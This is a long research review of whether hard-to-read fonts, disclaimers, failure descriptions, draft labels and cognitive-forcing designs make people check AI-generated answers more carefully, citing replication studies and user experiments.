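Some advice on interface design recommends making type hard to read on purpose. A late 2025 Harvard Business Review article on introducing AI tools at work suggested that speech transcription software could do this by "displaying words in harder-to-read font", so that people would read the transcript more closely and correct more of its errors. In *The study that just won't die*, a post on his behavioural science blog, Collins (2025) traced the advice to a famous experiment with 40 students, which later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce.

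### The argument from difficulty

The idea behind the advice, the disfluency hypothesis, has four steps:

1. Small, faint or oddly shaped type feels hard to read.
2. Readers mistake this feeling for a sign that the subject itself is hard.
3. People who think a task is hard set aside their first impression and think it through.
4. Thinking it through turns up errors that a quick reading misses.

*Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* explains that the typeface can affect how hard a problem seems without affecting how hard it is, because it changes only the surface of the text.

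If harder-to-read text did make people check more carefully, designers could just change the font, without needing a detector to find the doubtful passages. The font would apply to every word, including the errors that a model repeats with high confidence and that detectors tend to miss.

### The experiment with 40 students

Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues published the best-known test of the idea in 2007. They gave 40 Princeton undergraduates the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems devised by Shane Frederick, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the pair $1.10.

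In the second problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct answer is 5. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, not 24.

Half the students read the three problems in ordinary black 12-point type, and the other half read them in pale grey, italic, 10-point type. Students with the ordinary type solved an average of 1.90 problems, and those with the harder-to-read type solved 2.45. In the first group 10% solved all three, compared with 65% in the second. The result was surprising and easy to describe, and bestselling books by Malcolm Gladwell and Daniel Kahneman repeated it.

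### Seventeen experiments

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original data with 16 attempts to replicate the experiment, 13 of them their own, for a total of more than 7,300 people.

| | Princeton, easy type | Princeton, hard type | All 17 experiments, easy type | All 17 experiments, hard type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball solved | 80% | 75% | 42% | 41% |
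| Widgets solved | 20% | 80% | 45% | 46% |
| Lily pads solved | 90% | 90% | 55% | 55% |
| Average score (of 3) | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.43 | 1.42 |

None of the 16 later experiments found a significant benefit. The 95% interval for the combined result runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, so the largest plausible gain is under two percentage points per problem.

The table also helps to explain the original result, which came entirely from the widgets problem. Only 4 of the 20 students who read it in ordinary type solved it, compared with about half of another 300 Princeton students. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if the 20 had done as well as the other 300, the difference between the original groups would not have been statistically significant. That difference probably arose because the group with ordinary type happened to do unusually badly on this one problem, rather than because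 hard-to-read type helped the other group.

Alter, Oppenheimer and Nicholas Epley defended the idea by proposing that hard type helps only people who can benefit from thinking longer. That is reasonable, since some people can't solve these problems however long they try. But Meyer and colleagues found no benefit among Yale students, or at any score level on a general intelligence test. In two of their experiments, people tried the problems again after learning that the tempting answers were wrong. The 2,145 people who then solved all three had the ability, but on their first try they had averaged 2.46 correct with easy type and 2.45 with hard type.

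Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2021), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether poor arithmetic had hidden a benefit of hard-to-read type. They gave 310 people number problems and verbal problems that need no mathematics, both with tempting wrong answers. Hard-to-read type helped with neither, whatever the person's skill with numbers. Their updated analysis of 18 studies estimated the effect at −0.01 standard deviations and found the data about 150 times as likely if hard-to-read type has no effect on number problems as if it helps.

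Other reasoning tasks have produced similar results. In their original paper, Alter and colleagues also reported that hard-to-read type helped 41 people judge whether logical arguments were valid. Meyer and colleagues count one successful replication and four failures, and Collins adds a fifth failure from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments.

These corrections have not spread as widely as the claim. Collins reports that the 2007 paper had 344 citations in April 2015, when Meyer and colleagues' results were new, and 1,442 by November 2025. The two main papers reporting failed replications had 349 and 139. The Harvard Business Review article linked to a later review instead of the 2007 paper, and according to Collins, that review contains nothing about hard-to-read type improving accuracy or helping people correct errors.

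### Where the argument breaks down

In Meyer and colleagues' largest experiment, people rated the difficulty of reading hard type at 3.7 out of 5, against 1.8 for ordinary type. In the four studies that timed people, hard type also slowed them a little, from about 50 seconds to 53 for three problems. The extra three seconds may come from slower reading alone.

The evidence that hard-to-read type makes people think harder is much weaker. People's pupils tend to widen when they make a mental effort, but one experiment found no difference in widening between hard-to-read and easy-to-read type. Hard-to-read type also didn't make people less confident in their answers, which it should have done if it made the problems seem more difficult.

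The rest of the argument, that careful thinking improves people's answers, holds up better, at least for puzzles. In a second experiment with 311 people, Sirota and colleagues told participants to pay attention and reflect on the verbal problems, and they solved a substantially larger share. The instruction got people to think more carefully, which an awkward font had not done.

Checking an AI answer differs from solving a puzzle, however, because a puzzle contains everything the reader needs. Thinking harder about the words "born in 2002" won't reveal that the year is wrong. Someone who reads a transcript closely may notice a sentence that makes no sense, but will find a wrong word that fits the sentence only by replaying the recording. To help people catch such errors, hard-to-read type would have to prompt them to check another source, and none of these experiments gave them one.

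In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues (2013) distinguish how easy a problem is to read from how easily an answer comes to mind, and argue that the two affect reasoning differently. A chatbot gives its user a complete answer, so an answer comes to mind without effort even if a change of font makes the text harder to read.

Hard-to-read text might still make readers a little warier without making them think more carefully, since people in the trivia experiments believed statements slightly less when they were shown in low contrast. But readers would be warier of true statements as well as false ones.

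### Proofreading and longer texts

The closest test of the advice on transcripts comes from proofreading. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner tested a font that designers and behavioural scientists at RMIT University in Australia had made deliberately hard to read to aid memory. An article in Discover magazine, *How fonts affect learning and memory*, had suggested that reading such type more slowly may help people spot errors. Cushing and Bodner found that reading the text aloud improved proofreading but the font did not.

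The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022), a post by a group of cognitive psychologists, reports that participants rated reading aloud and reading silently as equally good, even just after doing much better when reading aloud. Asking users whether a checking aid works may therefore reveal very little about whether it does.

Hard-to-read type may also discourage readers. In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, people read a German scientific article of 2,780 words in one of three typefaces, from plain black Arial to a grey, italic script. The harder type did not affect how much their attention wandered or how well they understood the text, but it lowered their motivation. That makes it a poor choice for people who have to check AI text all day.

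Researchers on learning have been more hopeful about hard-to-read type, because reading words slowly might help people remember them. Meyer and colleagues thought in 2015 that the balance of evidence favoured this. Later tests of Sans Forgetica, the RMIT font, have been less favourable. In *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning*, people who read a passage about ground water remembered no more when some sentences were in the font, but remembered more when the same sentences were highlighted in yellow.

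### A real exception

The best evidence for hard-to-read type comes from an experiment on judging causes. Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, asked 116 students to imagine that they were doctors and to read the records of 40 patients, one at a time. Each record stated whether the patient had taken a fictitious drug and whether they had recovered. All the students saw 15 of 20 patients recover with the drug. The number who recovered without it was also 15 of 20 for students in the group where the drug was useless, but 3 of 20 in the group where it worked. The students then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

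People often credit a useless drug when most patients get better anyway. Students who read the records in Arial did this, rating the useless drug only about 3 points below the working one. Among students who read the records in Mistral, a font that imitates handwriting, the gap was about 21 points. They rated the useless drug 12 points lower than the Arial readers did, and the working drug no lower. The harder-to-read font made these students better at telling the two drugs apart, which a general warning doesn't do.

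This is one experiment with between 21 and 32 students in each group, and the 95% interval for the 12-point drop runs from about 3 points to 21. The original Princeton result also looked convincing at that size. The two findings need not conflict. Díaz-Lago and Matute suspect that hard-to-read type helped because their task was easy enough to leave students with effort to spare, whereas the Cognitive Reflection Test is demanding. Their students also had to read dozens of nearly identical records, which are tempting to skim. If that is why the font helped, a hard-to-read font might also help people who check long runs of similar AI outputs, such as extracted invoice figures, though nobody has tested this.

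Another exception is a large experiment, cited by Díaz-Lago and Matute, in which hard-to-read type reduced the framing effect, people's tendency to choose differently when the same odds are described as gains instead of losses. Meyer and Frederick also reproduced an earlier finding that fonts influence bets on football games, but the effect was tiny and disappeared when they reworded the question.

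### Hard type and recommendations

When a task feels hard, people may look for a shortcut. In eleven preregistered experiments with 9,042 people, Mohsenin and Munz (2025, *How perceptual disfluency affects consumer choices*) found that hard-to-read product information led people to rely more on what appealed to them intuitively, such as a familiar brand or a recommendation, and less on details such as technical specifications.

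Their conference paper, *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice* (2025), describes six such experiments in more detail. People chose between a product with better specifications and one with only a more appealing cue. The table shows how many picked the second.

| Product and question | Easy type | Hard type |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee grinder, with a chance of winning the one chosen | 54.2% | 64.4% |
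| Toaster, "which would you buy?" | 19.9% | 40.4% |
| Toaster, "which has better specifications?" | 9.9% | 15.9% (difference not significant) |

The appealing cue for the toaster was a recommendation, and the share of people who followed it doubled even though the recommended toaster had the worse specifications.

In a choice between blenders, the effect was about as large among people who could later recall all the product features, so participants had not simply skipped the text. Mohsenin and Munz think that people mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in choosing, and coped by thinking less deeply. Alter and colleagues had proposed that people make the same mistake but respond by thinking more deeply.

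That result would be harmful with AI advice. An answer about which laptop or insurance plan to buy usually contains a recommendation and the figures behind it, and a reader has to compare the figures to check the recommendation. If hard-to-read type makes this tiring, the easiest thing to do is accept the recommendation. The design would then increase the overreliance it is supposed to reduce. Feeling short of time made the effect stronger in Mohsenin and Munz's experiments, and people often turn to AI tools to save time.

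These experiments did not use AI recommendations, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. They also never recommended the better product, so they can't show whether hard-to-read type also makes people accept good advice more often. When people had to say which toaster had the better specifications, a question with a right answer, hard-to-read type made no reliable difference. It therefore probably has no effect on factual questions and probably leads to worse decisions when the choice is open.

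### Tests on AI text

No published experiment seems to have put AI-written text in hard-to-read type and counted the errors people caught. The closest is *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026), which gave six designers an AI tool for brainstorming products for students. In one condition, the tool went further than hard-to-read type and hid every second word of its suggestions, an idea taken from Alter and colleagues.

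Several of the designers coped by scanning the fragments for useful nouns and verbs. One said that the broken text was "pulling out keywords for me". Scanning may be fine for brainstorming, where a misreading can even lead to a new idea, but it is a poor way to check text because it easily misses a "not" or a wrong date. The designer who had copied the ordinary suggestions word for word gave up on the fragments. The study had only six participants, who all saw the ordinary version first, so it can suggest how users might react but not how often.

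Users may also mistake deliberate difficulty for a fault. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026), designers worked with a tool that produced rough images on purpose, to keep them from settling on a finished-looking idea too early. Some thought the odd results were "technical glitches", which probably lowered their enjoyment. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose, but explaining hard-to-read type would probably remove whatever effect it had. The disfluency hypothesis requires readers to attribute the difficulty to the subject rather than the type. When Mohsenin and Munz warned people in advance that the font would make reading harder, its effect on their choices shrank.

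Making the wording harder to follow may work no better than making the lettering harder to read. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), some AI answers offered alternatives and raised questions without giving users any basis for deciding. With these answers, people took longer and were more frustrated, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Polished AI prose may already be harder to read than it looks. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) compared human writing with text from nine recent models. All nine models used more rare word sequences, and most used more nouns and put related words further apart, features that make sentences harder to process. Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics, code and reasoning rewards dense text over clear text. It is an open question whether readers check such dense answers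 more often or skip to the conclusion.

### Readers who would pay most

Making type harder to read is likely to increase errors most among dyslexic readers. In *Dyslexia and Fonts*, children read passages in Times New Roman and in EasyReading, a font meant to be easier for dyslexic readers. Dyslexic children made an average of 14.2 mistakes in Times New Roman and 10.6 in EasyReading, while other children made 6.3 and 5.5. The researchers did not test a deliberately hard font, and they could not be sure whether the shapes of the letters or their size made the difference. *The Effect of Font Size on Reading Comprehension* also cites earlier research in which larger type helped younger and dyslexic readers but not older children.

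People with low vision would fare even worse. The Princeton students in the hard-type group read 10-point italics in what the researchers reported as 10% grey. On a white screen, text that pale has a contrast of about 1.25 to 1, and the usual accessibility guidelines for websites ask for at least 4.5 to 1. Many people with low vision could not read it without changing it. A blind person using a screen reader would get no protection, because they would hear the same smooth sentences whatever the type looked like.

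A company could let these readers switch to ordinary type. But it would have to offer the switch to everyone, because many people who need it have no diagnosis or don't want to declare one. Users who want a quick answer would then turn off the hard-to-read type too. Kocaballi and colleagues saw this problem in their small group, where the designer most inclined to copy the AI's words was also among the most strongly opposed to any obstacle.

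## Do warnings and draft labels change what people do?

Designers can also tell readers to be careful, and a message takes far less effort to read than awkward type. They can use three kinds of message. A general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", appears in the same words on every answer. A failure description identifies a mistake the system often makes, such as a bird-identification tool confusing two species of woodpecker. A status label, such as "Early Draft", marks a text as unfinished, whether or not it contains errors.

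Chatbots mostly carry general warnings, which take almost no effort to add. Blanchard and colleagues found in their review that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined.

### General warnings

Two of the experiments behind that conclusion used ChatGPT's own warning, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each written to make two diagnoses plausible. The students chose a diagnosis, read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one, and could then change their minds. They switched 15.3% of the time with no warning and 15.9% of the time with a prominent one.

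The students were already sceptical. They gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advisers, on average, in earlier experiments of this type, so a warning had little reliance left to reduce. The experiment could also have missed a real effect, since its 95% interval runs from roughly halving the odds of a switch to more than doubling them. And because both diagnoses were plausible, the advice was not clearly right or wrong, so the result can't show whether a warning reduces overreliance.

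Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same wording on people who were easier to sway. Most of their 603 US participants read a one-sided article written with ChatGPT that favoured trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information. The article increased agreement with the theory compared with a control group that read about a retiring radio host. Adding ChatGPT's disclaimer after the article did not significantly change either rating. The agreement ratings were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one.

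Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems absorb biases from their training data and sometimes invent facts. The passage lowered their trust in AI but not their agreement with the article. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers had become suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws.

Their second experiment, with 620 people, supports that explanation. A longer version of the passage again lowered trust without significantly changing agreement. A 77-word note after the article did reduce agreement. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Readers who got both the passage and the note agreed with the theory about as much as the control group did. The note alone did not reduce agreement significantly more than the passage alone, so the evidence that specific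 corrections work better than general warnings is only suggestive. Writing a correction also requires knowing what is wrong with the text, and a chatbot's developer usually doesn't.

Some readers may not take in a warning. In a German experiment, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. About half of them also read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor. This notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Of all the participants, 55% failed a question about what they had read on the chatbot's sources, but excluding them did not change the result. The chatbot's information was correct, however, so lower trust would not have been an improvement.

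The most encouraging result comes from *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in which 199 students in a university database course answered a hard multiple-choice question and then revised their answers with help from a GPT-4 tutor. The researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply to some students with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." The tutor handled the question badly, and after using it students' marks fell on average while their confidence rose. Marks fell by 0.14 out of 1 without the reminder and by 0.05 with it. Students who saw the reminder also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they added more of their own reasoning.

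Bo and colleagues recommend such reminders as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance, but the difference in marks narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The conditions also favoured the reminder, because anything that makes students stick to their first answer protects their marks when advice is mostly bad. With a good tutor, the same reluctance would have lowered their marks. The reminder was also part of the reply and varied in wording, whereas most products show a fixed line at the edge of the screen. In a separate experiment with 400 people, which Blanchard and colleagues also review, a permanent disclaimer reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

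### Why a constant message can't separate right answers from wrong ones

A message that appears on every answer doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Like smooth prose in the earlier calculation, it doesn't change the odds that an answer is right.

A general warning can still help indirectly. It can correct a reader's inflated view of the whole system, which lowers their acceptance of all its answers, as in the earlier worked example. It can also prompt the reader to check an answer, which can reveal whether it is right. Kiyak and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues measured what people concluded, not whether they looked anything up, so they could have missed a rise in checking. If checking did rise, it did not noticeably change people's conclusions.

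Warnings may also have little room to correct inflated views of AI, because most people already know that it makes mistakes. Researchers from Google and the Ad Council, a US non-profit that runs public-service campaigns, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Of those surveyed, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did.

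The survey also asked people to highlight words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. Four people marked "Verify the results" as helpful for each one who marked it as unhelpful. For "AI can make mistakes", the ratio was 1.5 to one. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give regular users concrete advice on checking answers instead of repeating vague warnings. These are preferences, not measured effects, and Google sells AI products that carry such notices. But some respondents asked for information that a general warning leaves out, including how often AI is wrong, which subjects it handles more reliably, and how to check an answer quickly.

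Adding detail can make a warning stronger without making it more useful. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 US adults the same five health conversations with a chatbot. For 116, the only caution was the line "AI can make mistakes" on the chat screen. The other 384 first went through a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with a bad answer to a health question and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some sets covered general risks and others covered risks specific to health.

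People who read the cards trusted chatbots less for health information, rating their trust 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 without the cards. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones. But the cards made no statistically significant difference to people's confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot, which was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them.

The cards did make people distinguish a little between tasks, shifting their preference from chatbots to ordinary search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment, but not for companionship. It is unclear whether this was an improvement, because the experiment did not measure how accurate people's decisions were. The cards seemed to help some people more than others. After reading them, people who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge were more confident, while people who enjoy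 analytical thinking less were less confident. Zhou and colleagues held people's attention with a five-second delay on each card and a payment at the end, neither of which most products could rely on.

### Descriptions of where a system fails

A failure description appears only on the kinds of case where a system does badly, so it can give users information that a constant warning can't. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions on 225 online workers. Each person either spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite photographs or identified birds. They worked without AI, with an AI's answers, or with both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

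The researchers used a simulated AI, which let them choose where it made errors. Each person judged 30 items, and most of the AI's errors were in two small groups, such as very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. On those items, people in the third condition saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

| Items each person judged | AI right | AI wrong |
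|---|---|---|
| 20 items without a description | 19 | 1 |
| 10 items with a description | 3 | 7 |

The descriptions appeared on seven of the AI's eight wrong answers but only three of its 22 right ones. The AI was therefore wrong on 70% of the items with a description and 5% of those without one, compared with 27% overall. A general warning on all 30 items would not have shown which answers were more likely to be wrong.

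People made only partial use of this information. Those with the AI and the descriptions did better than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite photographs, which people already classified correctly about 90% of the time. The descriptions did not produce a significant overall gain over the AI's answers alone in any task. Blanchard and colleagues write that the descriptions improved error detection and appropriate reliance in all three domains, which overstates these results.

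The benefit was clearest for two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working without AI, but those who also saw the descriptions did not.

On the hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve participants' accuracy on the items that had them. This is surprising because there were only two possible answers, so if an AI is right about a kind of review only 20% of the time, a person who always chooses the opposite will be right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every item with a description and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Someone who always followed the AI would have got 22 right, and participants averaged fewer than that. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but were not sure whether to override it. An accuracy figure leaves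 people to work out what to do, unlike a description that two birds are easily confused, which gives them something to look for.

Much of the gain came instead from items that had no description, where people tended to follow the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that linking the AI's failures to a few known groups made it seem more dependable elsewhere. This helped because the AI was right on 95% of those items. If the descriptions had left out a common type of error, people would have accepted more wrong answers for the same reason. Highlighting carries the same risk for text it leaves unmarked.

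The experiment had about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed moderate gains. Its descriptions also matched the errors perfectly, which would be harder to achieve for a chatbot that answers questions on nearly every subject. Its developer would have to measure where it fails and repeat the work after each major update. Narrow descriptions seem more practical, such as a note that a legal research tool often misstates the dates of judgments. They could be added where an error is both common and easy to check.

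### Draft labels

The best-known test of a status label comes from Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira. Its Teamwork Lab had 903 knowledge workers review a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to IT support. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. The proposal was to build a self-help site, but it included no plan for getting employees to use the site, and its measure of success was site visits instead of a fall in requests.

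The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to one of three versions. The first was unpolished. The second had been through an AI tool that corrected the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. The third was the polished version with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

Reviewers who saw the polished version without a label were 22% less likely to flag the missing adoption plan than those who saw the unpolished version, and 15% less likely to flag the poor measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback, 2.5 times as likely to rate the document as highly finalised, and 1.7 times as likely to agree that its author had put in a lot of effort.

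Reviewers spent 62% more time on the polished proposal and read it 31% more slowly, which does not fit the idea that polish hides errors by making a text feel easy to read. If that means 31% fewer words per minute, the polished version was also about 12% longer (1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12). Reviewers may have taken the professional look as a sign that the thinking was finished, or the denser business language may have made the flaws harder to see. Either way, reading slowly did not protect them, which fits the disappointing results for hard-to-read type.

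With the label and the request for feedback, the share of reviewers who rated the polished document as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and reviewers were as willing to criticise it as the unpolished version. Slightly more reviewers thought its author had put in high effort (69%, compared with 64% for the polished version without a label). Atlassian concludes that the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish.

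That conclusion is plausible, but Atlassian doesn't report how often the reviewers who saw the label flagged each flaw. It also gives the 22% and 15% drops without the underlying rates. Polish caused 11 in 100 reviewers to miss the first flaw if half of them flagged it in the unpolished version, but only about two in 100 if one in ten did.

The experiment also combined the label with the request for feedback, so it can't show which one mattered. A plain request such as "What have I missed?" might have worked as well without a label. A language model coded the reviewers' open-ended comments and could have made errors, especially if it counted vague criticism as flagging a flaw. The study is also a company's own research on a single document, published without the statistical detail outsiders would need to check it.

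All three versions contained the flaws, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A label that invites criticism may also lead reviewers to object to sound parts of a proposal. This does little harm in an early draft, because the author can ignore a bad suggestion. It matters more when someone is deciding whether to accept an answer, because they may reject a correct one.

Atlassian also reports that polish sharply reduced flaw detection among entry-level employees and people under 30, but made little difference to managers and people aged 46 or over. It attributes this to experience, which is reasonable, since a manager who has seen many projects fail may look for an adoption plan by habit. But the published results give no rates for these subgroups, and dividing 903 people by both version and age leaves much smaller groups to compare. An experienced manager might also be no better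 than anyone else at spotting an invented fact about an unfamiliar subject.

The flaws were gaps in a plan, which a careful reader could find by thinking about the proposal. A draft label might encourage that kind of thinking, but it would not show a reader that a date or citation is wrong. The setting was also social, and reviewers may hold back criticism of a colleague's finished work because they don't want to be rude or because it seems too late to change anything. A request for comments on an early draft removes both reasons. A chatbot's user has no colleague to offend, so part of the label's benefit may not carry over.

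### A draft label on every answer

Atlassian's reviewers saw the "Draft" label once, on one document, but a regular chatbot user would see it many times a day if the chatbot put it on everything it wrote. The label would often be fair, but it would have the same limitation as a general warning.

People would probably come to ignore a warning or draft label, but direct evidence for this is thin. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, claims to have found "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing a familiar notice. A school student ran the study with 52 people, who each read about ten short texts, some with disclaimers, and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The claim rests on a rating of 3.11 out of 5 for a banner above AI-related texts, compared with 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer. A missing disclaimer can't influence anyone, so the second figure suggests that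 the question did not measure influence well. The study also never compared early and late exposure to the same notice. One participant trusted the AI more because they took the disclaimer as a sign that it knew its own limits, so a label meant to encourage doubt could also increase trust.

Research in other fields gives better grounds for concern. Cabrera and colleagues suggest describing only common or serious failures, citing research on "alert fatigue", in which people who receive constant alerts begin to ignore them. Bo and colleagues also warn that the benefit of their classroom reminder may wear off.

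Ignoring a label that appears on every answer can be sensible. If 5% of answers are wrong, a user who checks every one will find no error 19 times out of 20, and will learn that the label does not predict errors. The descriptions used by Cabrera and colleagues did predict errors, since seven of the ten answers that carried one were wrong. In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the descriptions became more accurate as they worked through the 30 items. A quarter of an hour is too short to rule out fatigue, but the result suggests that people can learn to use a message that is usually right.

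Designers could therefore save draft labels for cases where they are informative. They could label only documents that the user is likely to pass on, such as reports or proposals, because the next reader does not know how carefully the author has checked them. This is close to the situation that Atlassian tested, and authors can already add such labels by hand when they want criticism. Designers could instead label only answers that a detector scores as doubtful, but then unlabelled answers may look approved. A product could also require the user to confirm that they have checked a document before it removes the label.

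## What happens when the interface asks people to check before accepting?

Designers add friction, meaning extra effort or delay, to an interface so that people think before acting. One example is making users confirm that they have checked a document. Researchers call friction that requires thought "cognitive forcing", a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt a hasty first impression. Readers can ignore a warning, but cognitive forcing makes them do something before they can go on. Other designs leave checking optional and try to make it quicker, for example by putting a source or a suggested next step beside a doubtful claim.

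### Three ways to make people think first

The best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI advice used photographs of meals. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked 199 people to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from about ten options, and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps with explanations. It was right on three quarters of the meals, but on the rest it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

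Some people saw the suggestion straight away, in one version with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- The suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button to see it.
- They answered on their own, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds, behind a message that the AI was processing the image, before the suggestion appeared.

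The table combines the three designs, because their results did not differ significantly from one another.

| Share of meals | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient the AI named | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
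| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter when people chose which ingredient to remove. On a stricter measure, which counts people as overreliant only if they copied both of the AI's wrong choices, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people who used the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI.

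Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy, apparently because it helped where the AI was wrong but hurt where it was right. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people must have removed the right ingredient on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right with forcing, against 72% without it. That loss of about 5 percentage points compares with a gain of 19 where the AI was wrong, so the two effects would cancel out if about one suggestion in five were wrong. This rough estimate suggests that forcing people to think about every answer would do harm in a system that is rarely wrong.

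Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it. The differences in average ratings were small. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also gave them lower ratings for trust and for willingness to use the system frequently, but those differences were not significant. The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that people did better on the AI's errors with the versions they trusted and liked less. Part of this correlation may not come from the interface, since people who trust an AI are more likely to copy its mistakes.

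The researchers also divided participants by Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. Low scorers improved only from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. On the first choice alone, however, the groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers. Low scorers seem to have caught the AI's mistake almost as often but were worse at finding the best replacement. High scorers also trusted the forcing designs less and were less willing to use them, while low scorers' ratings did not change significantly.

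### A disclaimer, highlighting and an unstated answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs on the same questions. The 400 participants, recruited online, answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They first answered alone, then read advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

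One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words with low generation probability. The fourth got an "implicit answer", which gave reasons for one option without naming it or, for the jars, left out the last step of the calculation, so people who wanted the answer had to work it out.

The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Overreliance here means following advice that did not improve the answer, and underreliance means ignoring advice that would have improved it. For the jars, any real movement towards the advice counts as following it. The d′ values are calculated from the overreliance and underreliance rates.

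| Design | Logic: overreliance | Logic: underreliance | Logic: d′ | Jars: overreliance | Jars: underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | 85% | 9% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | 78% | 9% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | 77% | 7% |
| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | 57% | 33% |

Highlighting and the implicit answer significantly reduced overreliance on the logic questions, but people who saw them also seem to have rejected more good advice. None of the designs significantly changed accuracy on either task. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after reading the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either their own answer or the advice was correct.

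The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. That is surprising, because the same sentence appeared on good and bad advice. The disclaimer may have prompted people to read more carefully, but the improvement may also be due to chance, because it was the only significant one in 12 comparisons, with p = 0.04 and no correction for the number of tests.

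The implicit answer more than tripled underreliance in the jar task, probably because many people kept their own guess when the arithmetic seemed like more effort than the advice was worth. Relative to the time they took for their first answer, people who used this design spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw plain advice.

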